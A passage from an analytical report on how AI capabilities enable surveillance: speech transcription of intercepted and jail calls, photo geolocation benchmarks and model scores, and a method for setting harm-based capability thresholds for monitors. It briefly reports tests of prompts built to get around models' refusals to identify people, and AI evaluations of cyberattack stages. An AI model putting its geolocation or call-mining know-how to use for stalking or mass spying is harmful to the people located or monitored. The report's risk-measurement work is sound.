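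Public benchmarks gave a very different impression of the technology. Cambridge University Engineering Department had the lowest error rate, 16 percent, in a 1997 test on broadcast news. In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its software had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of phone conversations, with an error rate of 5.9 percent. The NSA had been searching calls since 2004, so anyone who treated human-level accuracy as the warning sign would have been twelve years late.

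### The price of 10,000 hours

The jail in Suffolk County, New York, scanned as many as 600,000 minutes (10,000 hours) of calls a month, according to BusinessLIVE's *AI is just a phone call away in US prisons* (2021), a Thomson Reuters Foundation story. The table shows what transcribing that much audio would cost at three prices.

| Method | Price | Cost of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human transcription for British intelligence, 2009 | about £1,500 per hour of speech | £15 million |
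| Human transcription by Rev, an American company, 2023 | $1.50 per minute | $900,000 |
| OpenAI's hosted Whisper model, 2023 | $0.006 per minute | $3,600 |

The British price was for painstaking transcripts of difficult speech, which engineers needed to train their software, so it is a poor guide to the price of ordinary transcription. The two 2023 prices are a fairer comparison, and they differ by a factor of 250. A secret service could not send its recordings to Rev, and its own vetted linguists would probably cost more than Rev does. But it could download Whisper for free and pay only for computers and electricity.

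Once calls are transcribed, reading becomes the bottleneck. If people speak 150 words a minute, 10,000 hours of calls contain 90 million words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 6,000 hours to read them, or three years of full-time work. Transcription alone therefore saves only 40 percent of the listening time.

Keyword search reduces how much an analyst has to read, but only if the analyst can think of the right words. In Suffolk County, officials searched for "mara," which can mean a gang or a group of friends. A person planning a crime or a protest may not use any of the words being searched for.

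A language model can search the transcripts by subject instead of by word, and it can summarize them. If the calls last ten minutes on average, there are 60,000 of them. A 50-word summary of each comes to 3 million words, which one person could read in 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. If the model also ranks the calls, the analyst may need to read only the first few hundred summaries.

### Surveillance and spying

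The security expert Bruce Schneier foresaw this in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), which distinguishes two things a private detective might do. Surveillance produces a record of where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while spying produces a record of what you said.

He argued that phones, payment cards and websites had already made it cheap to put everyone under surveillance. Spying on everyone's conversations remained impractical because people had to listen to them and make sense of them. Now that AI could summarize conversations and sort them by topic, a government could ask who had discussed a subject in the past month, or who was planning to attend a protest. It would not need to choose suspects in advance, because it would have saved all the conversations.

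The essay gives no figures for costs or error rates. Schneier conceded that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but replied that people do too, and that software can be copied by the millions. His reply is good on cost but weaker on error, because a million copies of one model will all misunderstand the same slang word, while a human listener who misunderstands it misjudges only the calls she hears.

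NSA analysts were searching calls in bulk long before chatbots. Language models let machines handle more of the meaning of those calls.

Kim Taipale, who runs a policy research center, told The Intercept that automated flagging could be less invasive than human listening, because people can abuse what they hear. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that people fear the consequences of being overheard, whether a person or a machine is listening. Stanley's argument is stronger when a flag can lead to an arrest.

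### American intelligence and American jails

NSA documents show that the agency used speech recognition widely abroad, especially in Iraq, Afghanistan and Latin America. VoiceRT, a system introduced in Baghdad in 2006, was designed to index a million recordings a day. Thomas Drake, a former NSA linguist and whistleblower, said that after the September 11 attacks the agency had more recordings than its staff could listen to.

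How well the tools worked is less certain. The NSA credited them with finding smuggling tunnels in Tijuana and an Iranian call about forming a new government in Iraq, but it did so in memos promoting the technology to its own staff. In 2015 a director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said of transcribing phone conversations, "we are not very good at that." The documents also don't show how far the NSA used the software on Americans' calls. The NSA did not answer detailed questions about this, saying only that it applies rigorous privacy protections.

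The evidence about jails is better because reporters and campaigners can request public records. Suffolk County used Verus, a LEO Technologies product that relies on Amazon's transcription service. In a fact sheet, LEO Technologies, a California company, said there were millions of minutes of recordings and no agency could spare the staff hours needed to listen to them.

Between April 2019 and May 2020, Verus monitored more than 2.5 million calls in Suffolk County and produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports," about one for every 26,000 calls. Undersheriff Kevin Catalina said that Verus had prevented suicides, uncovered human trafficking and solved violent crimes. According to the county's records, it also flagged a call in which a prisoner told his father that the jail was covering up a Covid outbreak and talked about contacting the media. A report on the call went to jail staff and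 LEO employees.

Authorities in Calhoun County, Alabama, searched for calls in which prisoners praised the jail's cleanliness, hoping to use them to defend against lawsuits. A LEO executive cited this in a sales pitch to another jail. Stephanie Krent, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, objected that protecting the reputations of the people who run a jail is not a legitimate reason to monitor calls.

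In the institutions' defense, US courts allow broad monitoring of prisoners' calls for safety and crime-fighting, and prisoners know about it. LEO Technologies adds that both people on a call hear an announcement that the phone service is recording them. But they may not expect anyone to search their calls for complaints about the jail, and prisoners often have no other way to talk to their families.

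The Marshall Project (2025) found that many large prison phone companies now include AI monitoring by default, though they once sold it as an extra. In August, the sheriff's office in New Orleans announced plans to use AI to monitor its jail's calls, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

Securus, one of the biggest prison phone companies, has trained a model on years of prisoners' calls and messages. Its president, Kevin Elder, claims the model can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated," as 10News reported. Human agents check what it flags, which may be a lot. If such a model wrongly flagged one harmless call in a thousand, it would flag about 2,500 harmless calls in an archive the size of Suffolk County's. Even if it also found a call behind each of the 96 reports, fewer than 4 percent of its flags would be right.

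The software's purposes have also grown. LEO once stressed that Verus was not a biometric tool, but in July 2026 it launched a version that identifies speakers by voice (Stan, 2026, *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants to build voice profiles from millions of archived detainee calls. It told potential suppliers that it had not decided how long to keep them (Manríquez, 2026, *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*).

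The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, plans to buy an AI assistant that agents could question in plain English about wiretaps, phone records and locations. Wriston and Barragán (2026), in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search*, found the plan in a contract notice posted in October. The plan is close to what Schneier predicted, although the notice is evidence only of what the agency wants.

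### Israel's archive of Palestinian calls

Some claims about the Israeli army's archive of Palestinian phone calls are better supported than others. +972 Magazine and its partners based their August 2025 investigation on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The documents support the claim that there was a large storage project for Unit 8200. The claim that officers used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza and arrests in the West Bank comes from three unnamed intelligence sources. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

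Microsoft at first said it knew of no such surveillance, then opened a formal review. In September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. His *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* mentioned the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. This is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

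The review could not establish what the recordings contained or how officers used them. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company and its outside lawyers examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the ministry's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The summary also cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a Microsoft competitor.

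*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published by +972 Magazine in March 2025, gives the best account of how the Israeli army searches calls. Intelligence sources said Unit 8200 already used small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it. The army could use them to find people who expressed anger at the occupation or a desire to attack Israelis. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the results and choose suspects themselves. One source said the aim was sometimes only to meet a division commander's demand for 100 arrests a month.

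A poor transcript may be good enough for such a commander. The sources considered the number of arrests in the West Bank a more pressing problem than the models' accuracy, because a vague suspicion can justify six months of detention without trial, and the army can extend it. The army did not answer specific questions, but said that professionals oversee any use of such tools to ensure they are as accurate as possible.

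Unit 8200 was also training a much larger model to answer questions about particular people. Three security sources confirmed this, and an officer who presented himself as the project's leader had described it in a public lecture. It is unclear whether the army has used the model.

### Languages and mistakes

According to the same officer, the army built its own model because existing ones could handle formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Intercepted calls provided the dialect speech needed for training. A security source said that even a call about waiting outside a school, worthless as intelligence, was "gold" for this purpose. A service that records everybody therefore collects the data it needs to make its recordings searchable, while a service with a few wiretaps does not.

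Public software also covers more languages than it used to. Whisper handles 99, and its error rate is about 3 percent on a benchmark of clear English speech, according to OpenWhispr, which makes dictation software. Meta released models for more than 1,100 languages in 2023 and for more than 1,600 in November 2025. The company reported that its 2025 system got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of the languages it covers.

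Character error rates make transcription software look more accurate than word error rates would. If a program gets one letter in ten wrong at random, about 41 percent of five-letter words will contain an error (1 − 0.9⁵). Real mistakes cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but tapped calls are also noisier than most test recordings. In many languages, such software may already be good enough for keyword search even if it is too inaccurate for subtitles.

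Transcription programs make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested programs from five leading companies on interviews with Americans and found an average word error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. In a jail, misheard words could hide real threats and put innocent people on a list.

Invented sentences are a worse kind of transcription error. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper made up phrases or whole sentences in roughly 1 percent of the clips they tested, and that nearly 40 percent of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence. Engineers and researchers quoted by Fortune (2024) said they had never seen another transcription tool invent so much. OpenAI replied that it continually studies the problem and uses such findings to update its models.

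The word error rate barely reflects this danger, since an invented nine-word threat in a 300-word call adds only three percentage points. An officer could catch the invented threat by playing the recording, but officers who had used the Israeli system told Mednick and colleagues that this takes an extra step. The army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations.

### Who noticed

When OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, its model card (a document describing a model's uses and limits) listed building or scaling up surveillance and transcribing large volumes of communications among the possible misuses. OpenAI added that it did not expect the cost of transcription to be the limiting factor in surveillance projects.

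That was a reasonable view of the NSA, which had owned such software for years, but it is less convincing for smaller buyers. The jail in Cook County, Illinois, considered Verus and rejected it as too expensive, though the price covered more than transcription. OpenAI was also giving away a tool that any smaller buyer could use.

The release of Whisper drew little attention. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) work on language technology for Māori, so they were looking out for such news. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, they wondered why they had not heard more about the release from news outlets or social media.

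OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak, treats identifying a person by voice as a privacy and surveillance risk, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests. That training does not stop someone who only wants a transcript. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind frameworks discussed above sets a threshold for transcription.

Governments tracked the accuracy of speech recognition closely, but they did so as customers. DARPA ran repeated evaluations, which the NSA helped steer, and according to the British working group the results were not made public. Oversight bodies said nothing publicly about the technology. David Medine, who chaired the federal privacy board, told The Intercept that the board's reports contained only what the intelligence agencies had agreed to declassify, so the board may have known more than it published.

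Secrecy does not fully explain that silence. A 2011 NSA classification guide listed as unclassified the fact that the agency had built speech-to-text models. The board could presumably have told the public that the models existed, even if it could not reveal which programs used them.

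## Geolocation: finding where a photograph was taken

Researchers have published geolocation scores since 2008, whereas governments kept many of their speech recognition tests secret. Geolocation is also the basis of GeoGuessr, an online game launched in 2013 that shows players a Google Street View scene and gives them points for marking a spot on a map close to its location.

### From matching to reasoning

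In 2008, James Hays and Alexei Efros of Carnegie Mellon University introduced Im2GPS, which compared a new photograph with about six million others labeled with coordinates. It estimated where the photograph was taken from the locations of those most similar in color, texture and layout. This can work for a landmark such as the Eiffel Tower, but it is less reliable for a sandy beach that looks much like thousands of others.

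Google's 2016 system PlaNet divides the world map into some 26,000 cells, which are small where people take many photographs and large in deserts. Its neural network is trained to estimate how likely a photograph is to come from each cell, without needing to find a similar picture. When a scene is ambiguous, the network can spread the probability across several countries. However, even a correct cell may cover a large area.

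PIGEON, developed at Stanford University in 2023, combined the two ideas. Lukas Haas and colleagues took CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images to match pictures with words, and trained it further on street scenes. PIGEON used the features this model had learned to choose a cell, then compared the photograph with known places inside that cell to refine its guess.

General-purpose models work more like a human expert. Casapu, a GeoGuessr world champion, told Georgia Tech that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, and then turns to vegetation, landscape and architecture. *Not Where You Think* (2026), a study of how to protect photographs, describes a similar process in AI models, which break the task into steps, compare hypotheses and, if they have the tools, check their ideas on the web.

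Researchers score all these methods by the share of photographs that a program places within a given distance of the true location. *Street-Level Geolocalization Using Multimodal Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists the usual distances: 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). Its system gave a general-purpose model similar photographs with known locations, and placed 17.1 percent of a standard set of about 3,000 photographs within 1 km. An earlier system that used OpenAI's GPT-4V had the same score.

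*SpotAgent* (2026), which reasons and uses tools but does not match against tagged photographs, placed 14.1 percent of the same set within 1 km and 40.4 percent within 25 km. Matching therefore still seems to help narrow a location to within a few kilometers. *Pinpoint* (2026), another matching system, cut the average error by 118 km compared with the previous best method on a large street-view benchmark whose test images are all at least 1 km from any training image.

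### How close is close enough

A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 square kilometers. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometer, it contains about 31,000 people, so a stalker who knows only that a photograph was taken somewhere inside it still has a lot of searching to do. In farmland with 20 people per square kilometer, it contains about 60. The table gives rough judgments of how precise a location has to be for different purposes.

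| Harm | Precision needed | Closest standard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking someone who lives in a city | A street or building | None, since 1 km is too coarse |
| Stalking someone who lives in a remote farmhouse | About 1 km | 1 km |
| Following the movement of enemy troops | A town | 25 km |
| Learning which country an exile has fled to | The right country | 750 km, though borders matter more than distance |
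| Aiming a missile | A few meters | None |

A score at 25 km therefore helps in judging the danger to an army, but it is nearly useless for a woman hiding from a former partner in a city. Even the "street" threshold counts guesses as correct when they are too far off for most stalking.

Some commercial tools can already identify the specific building in a photograph. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, describes Raven, formerly called GeoSpy, which police use to identify which Airbnb or Zillow property appears in a photograph of a room. According to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office use it, and a picture of a washing machine is sometimes enough to identify the property. This kind of search depends on having pictures of the right rooms, so a benchmark of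 outdoor scenes cannot detect progress in it.

### Why an average error misleads

Suppose that two programs each locate 100 photographs. The first misses every one by 40 km. The second places 30 within 100 meters and misses the other 70 by 1,000 km. The first has an average error of 40 km and the second about 700 km, so a ranking by average error would put the first program far ahead. But the first never finds the right street, while the second does so 30 percent of the time. An army tracking troops would choose the first program and a stalker would choose the second. (These figures are invented.)

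Real results show the same problem. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) tested models on more than 1,500 Street View images from towns and cities. OpenAI's o1 had a mean error of 681 km but a median error of 183 km, because a few guesses on the wrong continent can pull the mean far above the median. The choice of average also changed the ranking. GPT-4o had a larger mean error than a Gemini Pro model (877 km against 783 km) but a smaller median error (216 km against 287 km).

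The median is harder to distort, but it describes only the middle guess. If the error on the easiest tenth of photographs fell from 500 meters to 50, the median would not change, even though those might be the only guesses precise enough to lead someone to a particular address.

Averaging scores across different tasks adds to the confusion. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested models on 500 multiple-choice questions about countries and 310 tasks that required finding a street, with web search optional. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, averaged 56 percent accuracy. That average does not show whether the model was good at finding streets or only at identifying countries.

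### Results for 2026 models

In the largest recent test, the AI developer Anthropic used 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr (*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, September 2026). The researchers removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as close-ups, and balanced the rest by continent. The models had no web search, image search or hidden location data, so they had to rely on the images and their training.

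| Model | Median error | Share within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had equal median errors, but Kimi K3 placed about 1,000 of the 6,000 photographs within 1 km of where they were taken, compared with about 600 for Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 nearly matched Opus 5 at that distance, even though Opus 5's median error was less than half as large. A monitor who looked only at medians would therefore underestimate Kimi K3's ability, which is already hard to control because anyone can download the model and run it without a company watching.

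The models might have memorized some of these photographs from their training data. But the researchers found a similar pattern of results with pictures from after the models' knowledge cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the scores. The researchers attribute the Mythos models' lead to better vision and wider knowledge. In one case, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand and answered Melbourne and Wellington.

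Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos." It had no human scores for the same photographs, so it used results from 458 GeoGuessr duels that Haas and colleagues analyzed. Players in the top 0.01 percent had a median error of 151 km, those in the next division 174 km, and those in a mid-level division 1,714 km.

This comparison is suggestive but rough. The players had an advantage because they could turn and move around in a Street View scene, whereas each model saw one still picture. But Flickr pictures may be easier to place than a random stretch of road, because people often photograph famous sights. The result also depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The people in the February 2025 Street View test had a median error of 3,624 km, 24 times that of the top players. Almost any current model would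 beat the people in that test, but only the Mythos models had a lower median error than the top players.

A score for single photographs may understate the risk to someone who posts often. If a model has a 23.7 percent chance of placing each picture within 1 km of where it was taken, and its errors are independent, it has a 93 percent chance of placing at least one of ten pictures that closely (1 − 0.763¹⁰). It may still not find the person's home, because many of the pictures will come from elsewhere and whoever is using the model may not know which answer is right.

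### Bellingcat's trials

Bellingcat, a group of journalists who investigate using public material, has tested chatbots on geolocation since 2023. In its first trial, Bing's chatbot imitated an investigator's reasoning but could not locate images by itself, and Google's Bard was hardly better, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its staff's travel photographs and compared the results with those of Google Lens, which searches for similar images. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse.

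Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the trial with newer models and the 20 original photographs it had not published. Google's AI Mode did best. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, even in its "Thinking" and "Pro" versions. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* includes a photograph of a street with skyscrapers that o4-mini-high located correctly and GPT-5 Thinking placed in the wrong country. A monitor who assumed that a newer flagship model would be better at everything would have been wrong about geolocation that summer.

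In a harder trial in October 2026, Postma and Ramalho (2026, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*) gave each model 52 photographs that had never been online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 photographs within 1 km of the right location, and the leaders placed more than half within 25 km. Ten out of 52 is 19 percent, but with so few photographs the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 32 percent. The result is therefore compatible with the scores of Anthropic's best models on Flickr, with the advantage that the testers do not sell the models.

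Postma and Ramalho also dealt with the last few kilometers, which GeoGuessr scores conceal. On GeoGuessr's world map, the score is approximately

score = 5,000 × e^(−d/1,490)

where d is the error in kilometers. A guess 2,000 km away earns about 1,300 points and one 200 km away about 4,400. But a guess 5 km away earns 4,983 and one 500 meters away 4,998, which is almost the same. The journalists therefore added a logarithmic score, in which every tenfold reduction in distance counts equally, whether from 500 km to 50 or from 5 km to 500 meters. It suits investigators well, and would suit anyone monitoring the risk of stalking.

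By that stricter standard, no model was close to perfect. The best could usually find the right area, under some conditions faster than a person, but the journalists concluded that people still have to confirm the exact spot. A wrong answer could ruin an investigation or, in a military operation, get the wrong people killed.

### The system card record

OpenAI tested CLIP's ability to locate the Im2GPS photographs as early as 2021, and Georgia Tech lecture slides use that work to show how general models entered the field. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety document for the first version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, covers geolocation under privacy. OpenAI used public datasets to test whether the model could, for example, name the city in a picture, and warned that this ability could expose people who want to keep their location private.

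According to the card, the model usually could not go beyond naming the city, which made it less likely that someone could find a person's precise location "via the model alone." This was a fair description of a chatbot without tools, but the system that combined GPT-4V with a collection of tagged photographs placed about one picture in six within 1 km of where it was taken.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released on April 16, 2025, could crop and rotate a picture and search the web while they reasoned (OpenAI, 2025). Their system card reports no geolocation test. OpenAI had dropped the test from its published safety results just as its models gained tools that could make its earlier, reassuring result obsolete. OpenAI may have tested geolocation privately, but outsiders had no new figure to compare with the old one.

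OpenAI still tested some privacy risks in pictures, and the same card reports how well the models refused to identify a person from a photograph. On requests designed to get around the refusals, o3 scored 0.95 and o4-mini 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the older o1. OpenAI needed this test because it had a rule against naming people, but it had no similar rule against naming places. That is a simpler explanation for the missing geolocation test than lack of prestige.

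The public noticed within days. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) tried eight pictures and found that ChatGPT got five right and came close on the other three. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reported that users' "reverse location searches" were going viral, and warned that people could publish someone's address to invite harassment. The programmer Simon Willison described his own trial in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025). After the journalist Kelsey Piper posted that o3 had recognized a beach in Monterey, California, Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* tried the model on hard pictures.

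ChatGPT could already do some of this before o3, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time. Awareness grew suddenly in 2025 because anyone with a subscription could upload a holiday picture and watch the model work, which was more entertaining than a privacy test had been in 2023.

OpenAI responded in a statement, reprinted by PetaPixel, that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals, and watched for abuse. The statement gave no accuracy figures for geolocation. Despite the attention, the vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no location score either. It reports only how safely the model handles prohibited requests that combine text and images.

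More people outside OpenAI began to measure the risk. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), which appeared in the same month as o3, criticized existing tests for omitting selfies and everyday pictures taken in private places. It sorted pictures into three levels of privacy risk and distinguished the risk to an identifiable person, whose movements a picture may reveal, from the risk to a household, whose address a picture can expose even if nobody is in the frame. Privacy International ran its own demonstrations for *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), which warned of tracking and threats to women.

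The April publicity may have encouraged some of this work, but not all of it, since the Street View study came out in February 2025. Evidence of misuse can also lead a company to measure a component capability, as when Anthropic designed its September 2026 tests to complement its misuse report.

Monitors do sometimes notice such abilities. OpenAI tested geolocation more than a year before it became a news story, but it failed to repeat the test and publish the results as its models improved. Anthropic's measurements are newer, but no threshold in its safety framework depends on them.

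### Beneficial uses, refusals and restricted tools

Journalists use geolocation to check whether a video of an airstrike or a massacre was filmed where someone claims it was. In a comment reposted by Willison (2025), Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the new models to an electric whisk, which does the same job as a hand whisk but faster, and added that somebody still has to check the result. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* found that models were better at identifying a picture's location than its date, and worst at identifying the photographer. When a model got the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

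Rescuers could use the same skill to find people after a disaster. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) lists disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the benefits, and stalking and surveillance among the risks. Child protection may be the strongest case for precise tools. Police who find pictures of abuse often have few clues except the room. Since 2017, Europol has published images of objects from the backgrounds of such pictures and asked the public where the objects come from. A program that recognized the room could lead officers to a child much sooner.

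A company could make its models refuse to locate photographs. That would probably stop some impulsive stalkers, who may not know how to run a model on their own computer. It would also stop journalists and rescuers from using the models for this purpose, while a determined stalker could use Kimi K3 instead. Refusals are currently rare. In the October trial, Postma and Ramalho recorded four refusals by the commercial service GeoSeer and one by a Mistral model, out of 52 photographs each. The journalists had no reason to make an openly threatening request, so the trial does not show how the models would respond to one.

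Researchers have also looked for a less drastic rule than refusing every request. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ask whether models respect the setting in which somebody shared a picture. A model that did so could name the mountain in a tourist's panorama but decline to work out the street in a casual selfie, because the person who posted it may not have meant to reveal so much. This seems a better aim, but a worried parent and an abusive former partner can upload the same selfie with the same plausible story, and the model cannot tell from the picture which of them is asking.

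Developers could also limit a chatbot to naming the city where a photograph was taken. That would satisfy most tourists and geography students and would be little help in finding a particular apartment in a city. But an army could still learn which town a unit had reached, and the answer would be too vague for an investigator who had to prove where a bomb fell.

Companies can instead reserve the precise tools for approved customers, as with Raven and the police. This keeps out ordinary stalkers, who cannot open a police account, while still letting officers search for a missing child. The protection depends on how carefully each department controls its searches, and it does little for people whose own government is looking for them.

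People who share photographs may eventually be able to protect themselves. *Not Where You Think* uses the models' own reasoning to identify which details reveal a picture's location, and aims to make the location harder to infer before anyone posts the picture. Such a tool can help only with pictures that haven't been posted yet, and only if people think to use it.

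## Ways to find enabling components early

In each of the three cases, somebody published a measurement of the ability years before it became cheap. In 2008, researchers linked film ratings to people and estimated where photographs were taken, and engineers had compared speech recognition programs in public since the 1990s. Hardly anybody said in advance which result should cause concern or how to respond to it. Monitors could do that by working back from a harm to the abilities it requires, instead of asking what a new model can do.

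### From a harm to a threshold

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a harm and a particular kind of actor.
2. List the steps this actor must complete.
3. Estimate the success rate, daily volume and cost of each step, and find the bottleneck.
4. Name the ability that would relieve the bottleneck, and any other way around it.
5. Set a threshold for that ability on four measures: quality, cost, availability, and the work needed to integrate it with the other steps.
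6. Decide who must do what if the ability crosses the threshold.
7. Repeat the measurement on a fixed schedule, and look for the next bottleneck when the current one gives way.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing AI safety tests, also recommends starting with a specific threat and then identifying the abilities it requires. It prioritizes abilities that relieve a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work or allow an operation to grow. The guide warns that abilities are hard to define. Transcription, for example, could count as one ability or as a separate ability for each language.

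The numbers in this example are illustrative. A small country's security service taps 100,000 calls a day in a minority language and wants to find callers who mention certain opposition figures. It employs 20 linguists, who can each transcribe 20 five-minute calls a day, or 400 between them. One call in 50 mentions one of these figures, so the linguists find eight relevant calls a day. Analysts have time to read 300 relevant calls a day, so transcription is the bottleneck.

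These figures also give a threshold price for the software. If it caught the name in half of the relevant calls, it would flag one call in 100, not counting false matches. It would have to transcribe 30,000 calls a day, or 2,500 hours of audio, to keep the analysts fully occupied. If the service can spend $1,000 a day, the software becomes practical at $0.40 per hour of audio. A lower price would help little until the service hired more analysts.

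The table shows how a monitor might score the software at three yearly checks.

| Measure (all values illustrative) | Threshold | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: share of relevant calls in which it catches the name | 50% | 20% | 55% | 70% |
| Cost per hour of audio | $0.40 | $60 | $12 | $0.36 |
| Availability | Anyone can get it | Research labs only | Sold to governments | Free download |
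| Integration: weeks of an engineer's time | 4 | 50 | 20 | 3 |
| Thresholds met | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Quality is measured by the share of relevant calls found, because British intelligence got useful search results even from transcripts with very high word error rates. The monitor should not average the four measures, since a free program that never recognizes a name is no danger. A reasonable rule is to put the ability on a watch list once it meets the quality threshold and issue a warning once it meets all four. Under this rule, the monitor would start watching in year 2 and issue a warning in year 3.

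A richer state would need its own row of thresholds. A service with $30,000 a day could afford software at $12 an hour, buy it as a government customer and pay an engineer for 20 weeks, so the warning for that service should come in year 2.

Estimating success rates is the least reliable part of the procedure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimated the chance that one type of AI-assisted cyberattack would succeed from start to finish in two ways. Evidence from a test gave 0.60, while multiplying separate estimates for each phase gave 0.084, about a seventh as much. The paper leaves the discrepancy unexplained. Modest errors could produce such a gap, because underestimating every step of a seven-step chain by a quarter makes the product about 7.5 times too low. Even a single test of the whole chain is useful for checking the multiplied estimate.

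Testing only bottlenecks keeps the list of abilities manageable, even if almost every ability is a step in something harmful. Twenty harms with seven steps each have 140 steps but only 20 bottlenecks, or perhaps 30 if some harms have two steps that are almost equally limiting. One transcription test might also serve several harms. If each test takes two weeks to build and one day a quarter to run, 30 tests would need 60 weeks of building and 24 weeks of running in the first year. That is about two people's work, falling to roughly half of one person's time afterward. These figures are guesses, and collecting recordings in a minority language could take much longer than two weeks. A single general score would take less work, but it would not cover specialized programs or prices.

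Companies could share the work of building the tests. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities," the smaller components a model needs before it can do something highly dangerous. Each developer would then use the same measures. The proposal covers only components of catastrophic harm, as existing safety frameworks do, but a standards body could use the same method for components of surveillance or stalking.

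### Attack chains in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity specialists have long analyzed attacks step by step. A model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin divides a typical attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's aim. The stages help defenders decide where to interrupt an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue based on real attacks, describes attackers' methods in more detail.

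Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted these tools for testing AI. They assembled a "basket" of seven typical attacks, an idea borrowed from how economists measure inflation. They used incident records and expert interviews to find the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill, then selected tests for those stages. They proposed combining the results into a score for how much a model reduces the time, effort or skill an attack takes.

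The team recommends measuring how long a model takes to do a task compared with a person or older software, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets. Ordinary benchmarks usually measure only the success rate. The other three measurements could show that the task is becoming less expensive or that more people can do it.

In the team's first results, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40 percent of the challenges in avoiding detection, an area that testers had neglected, but only 6 percent in exploiting software flaws, the area they had studied most. It solved 30 percent in developing malicious software and 11 percent in gathering information. The samples were small. The percentages fit 6 of 15, 1 of 16, 3 of 10 and 1 of 9, so one more success in gathering information would have doubled that score. The team inferred possible savings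 from these success rates but did not measure how much time or money the model saved.

Mainstream AI risk monitoring has since begun to use the attack chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adapted the team's diagram to explain how AI can help attackers at several stages.

Some other harms do not follow such a neat order. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, found the chain useful for planning where to intervene but less accurate as a description of events, because the stages overlap, repeat and run in parallel. Propagandists may write new articles while they are still spreading old ones. For harms like this, a monitor could ask which activity takes most of the staff's time. A chain describes call surveillance better, because a service has to record a call before it can search the recording.

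### CSET's attempt to measure two components

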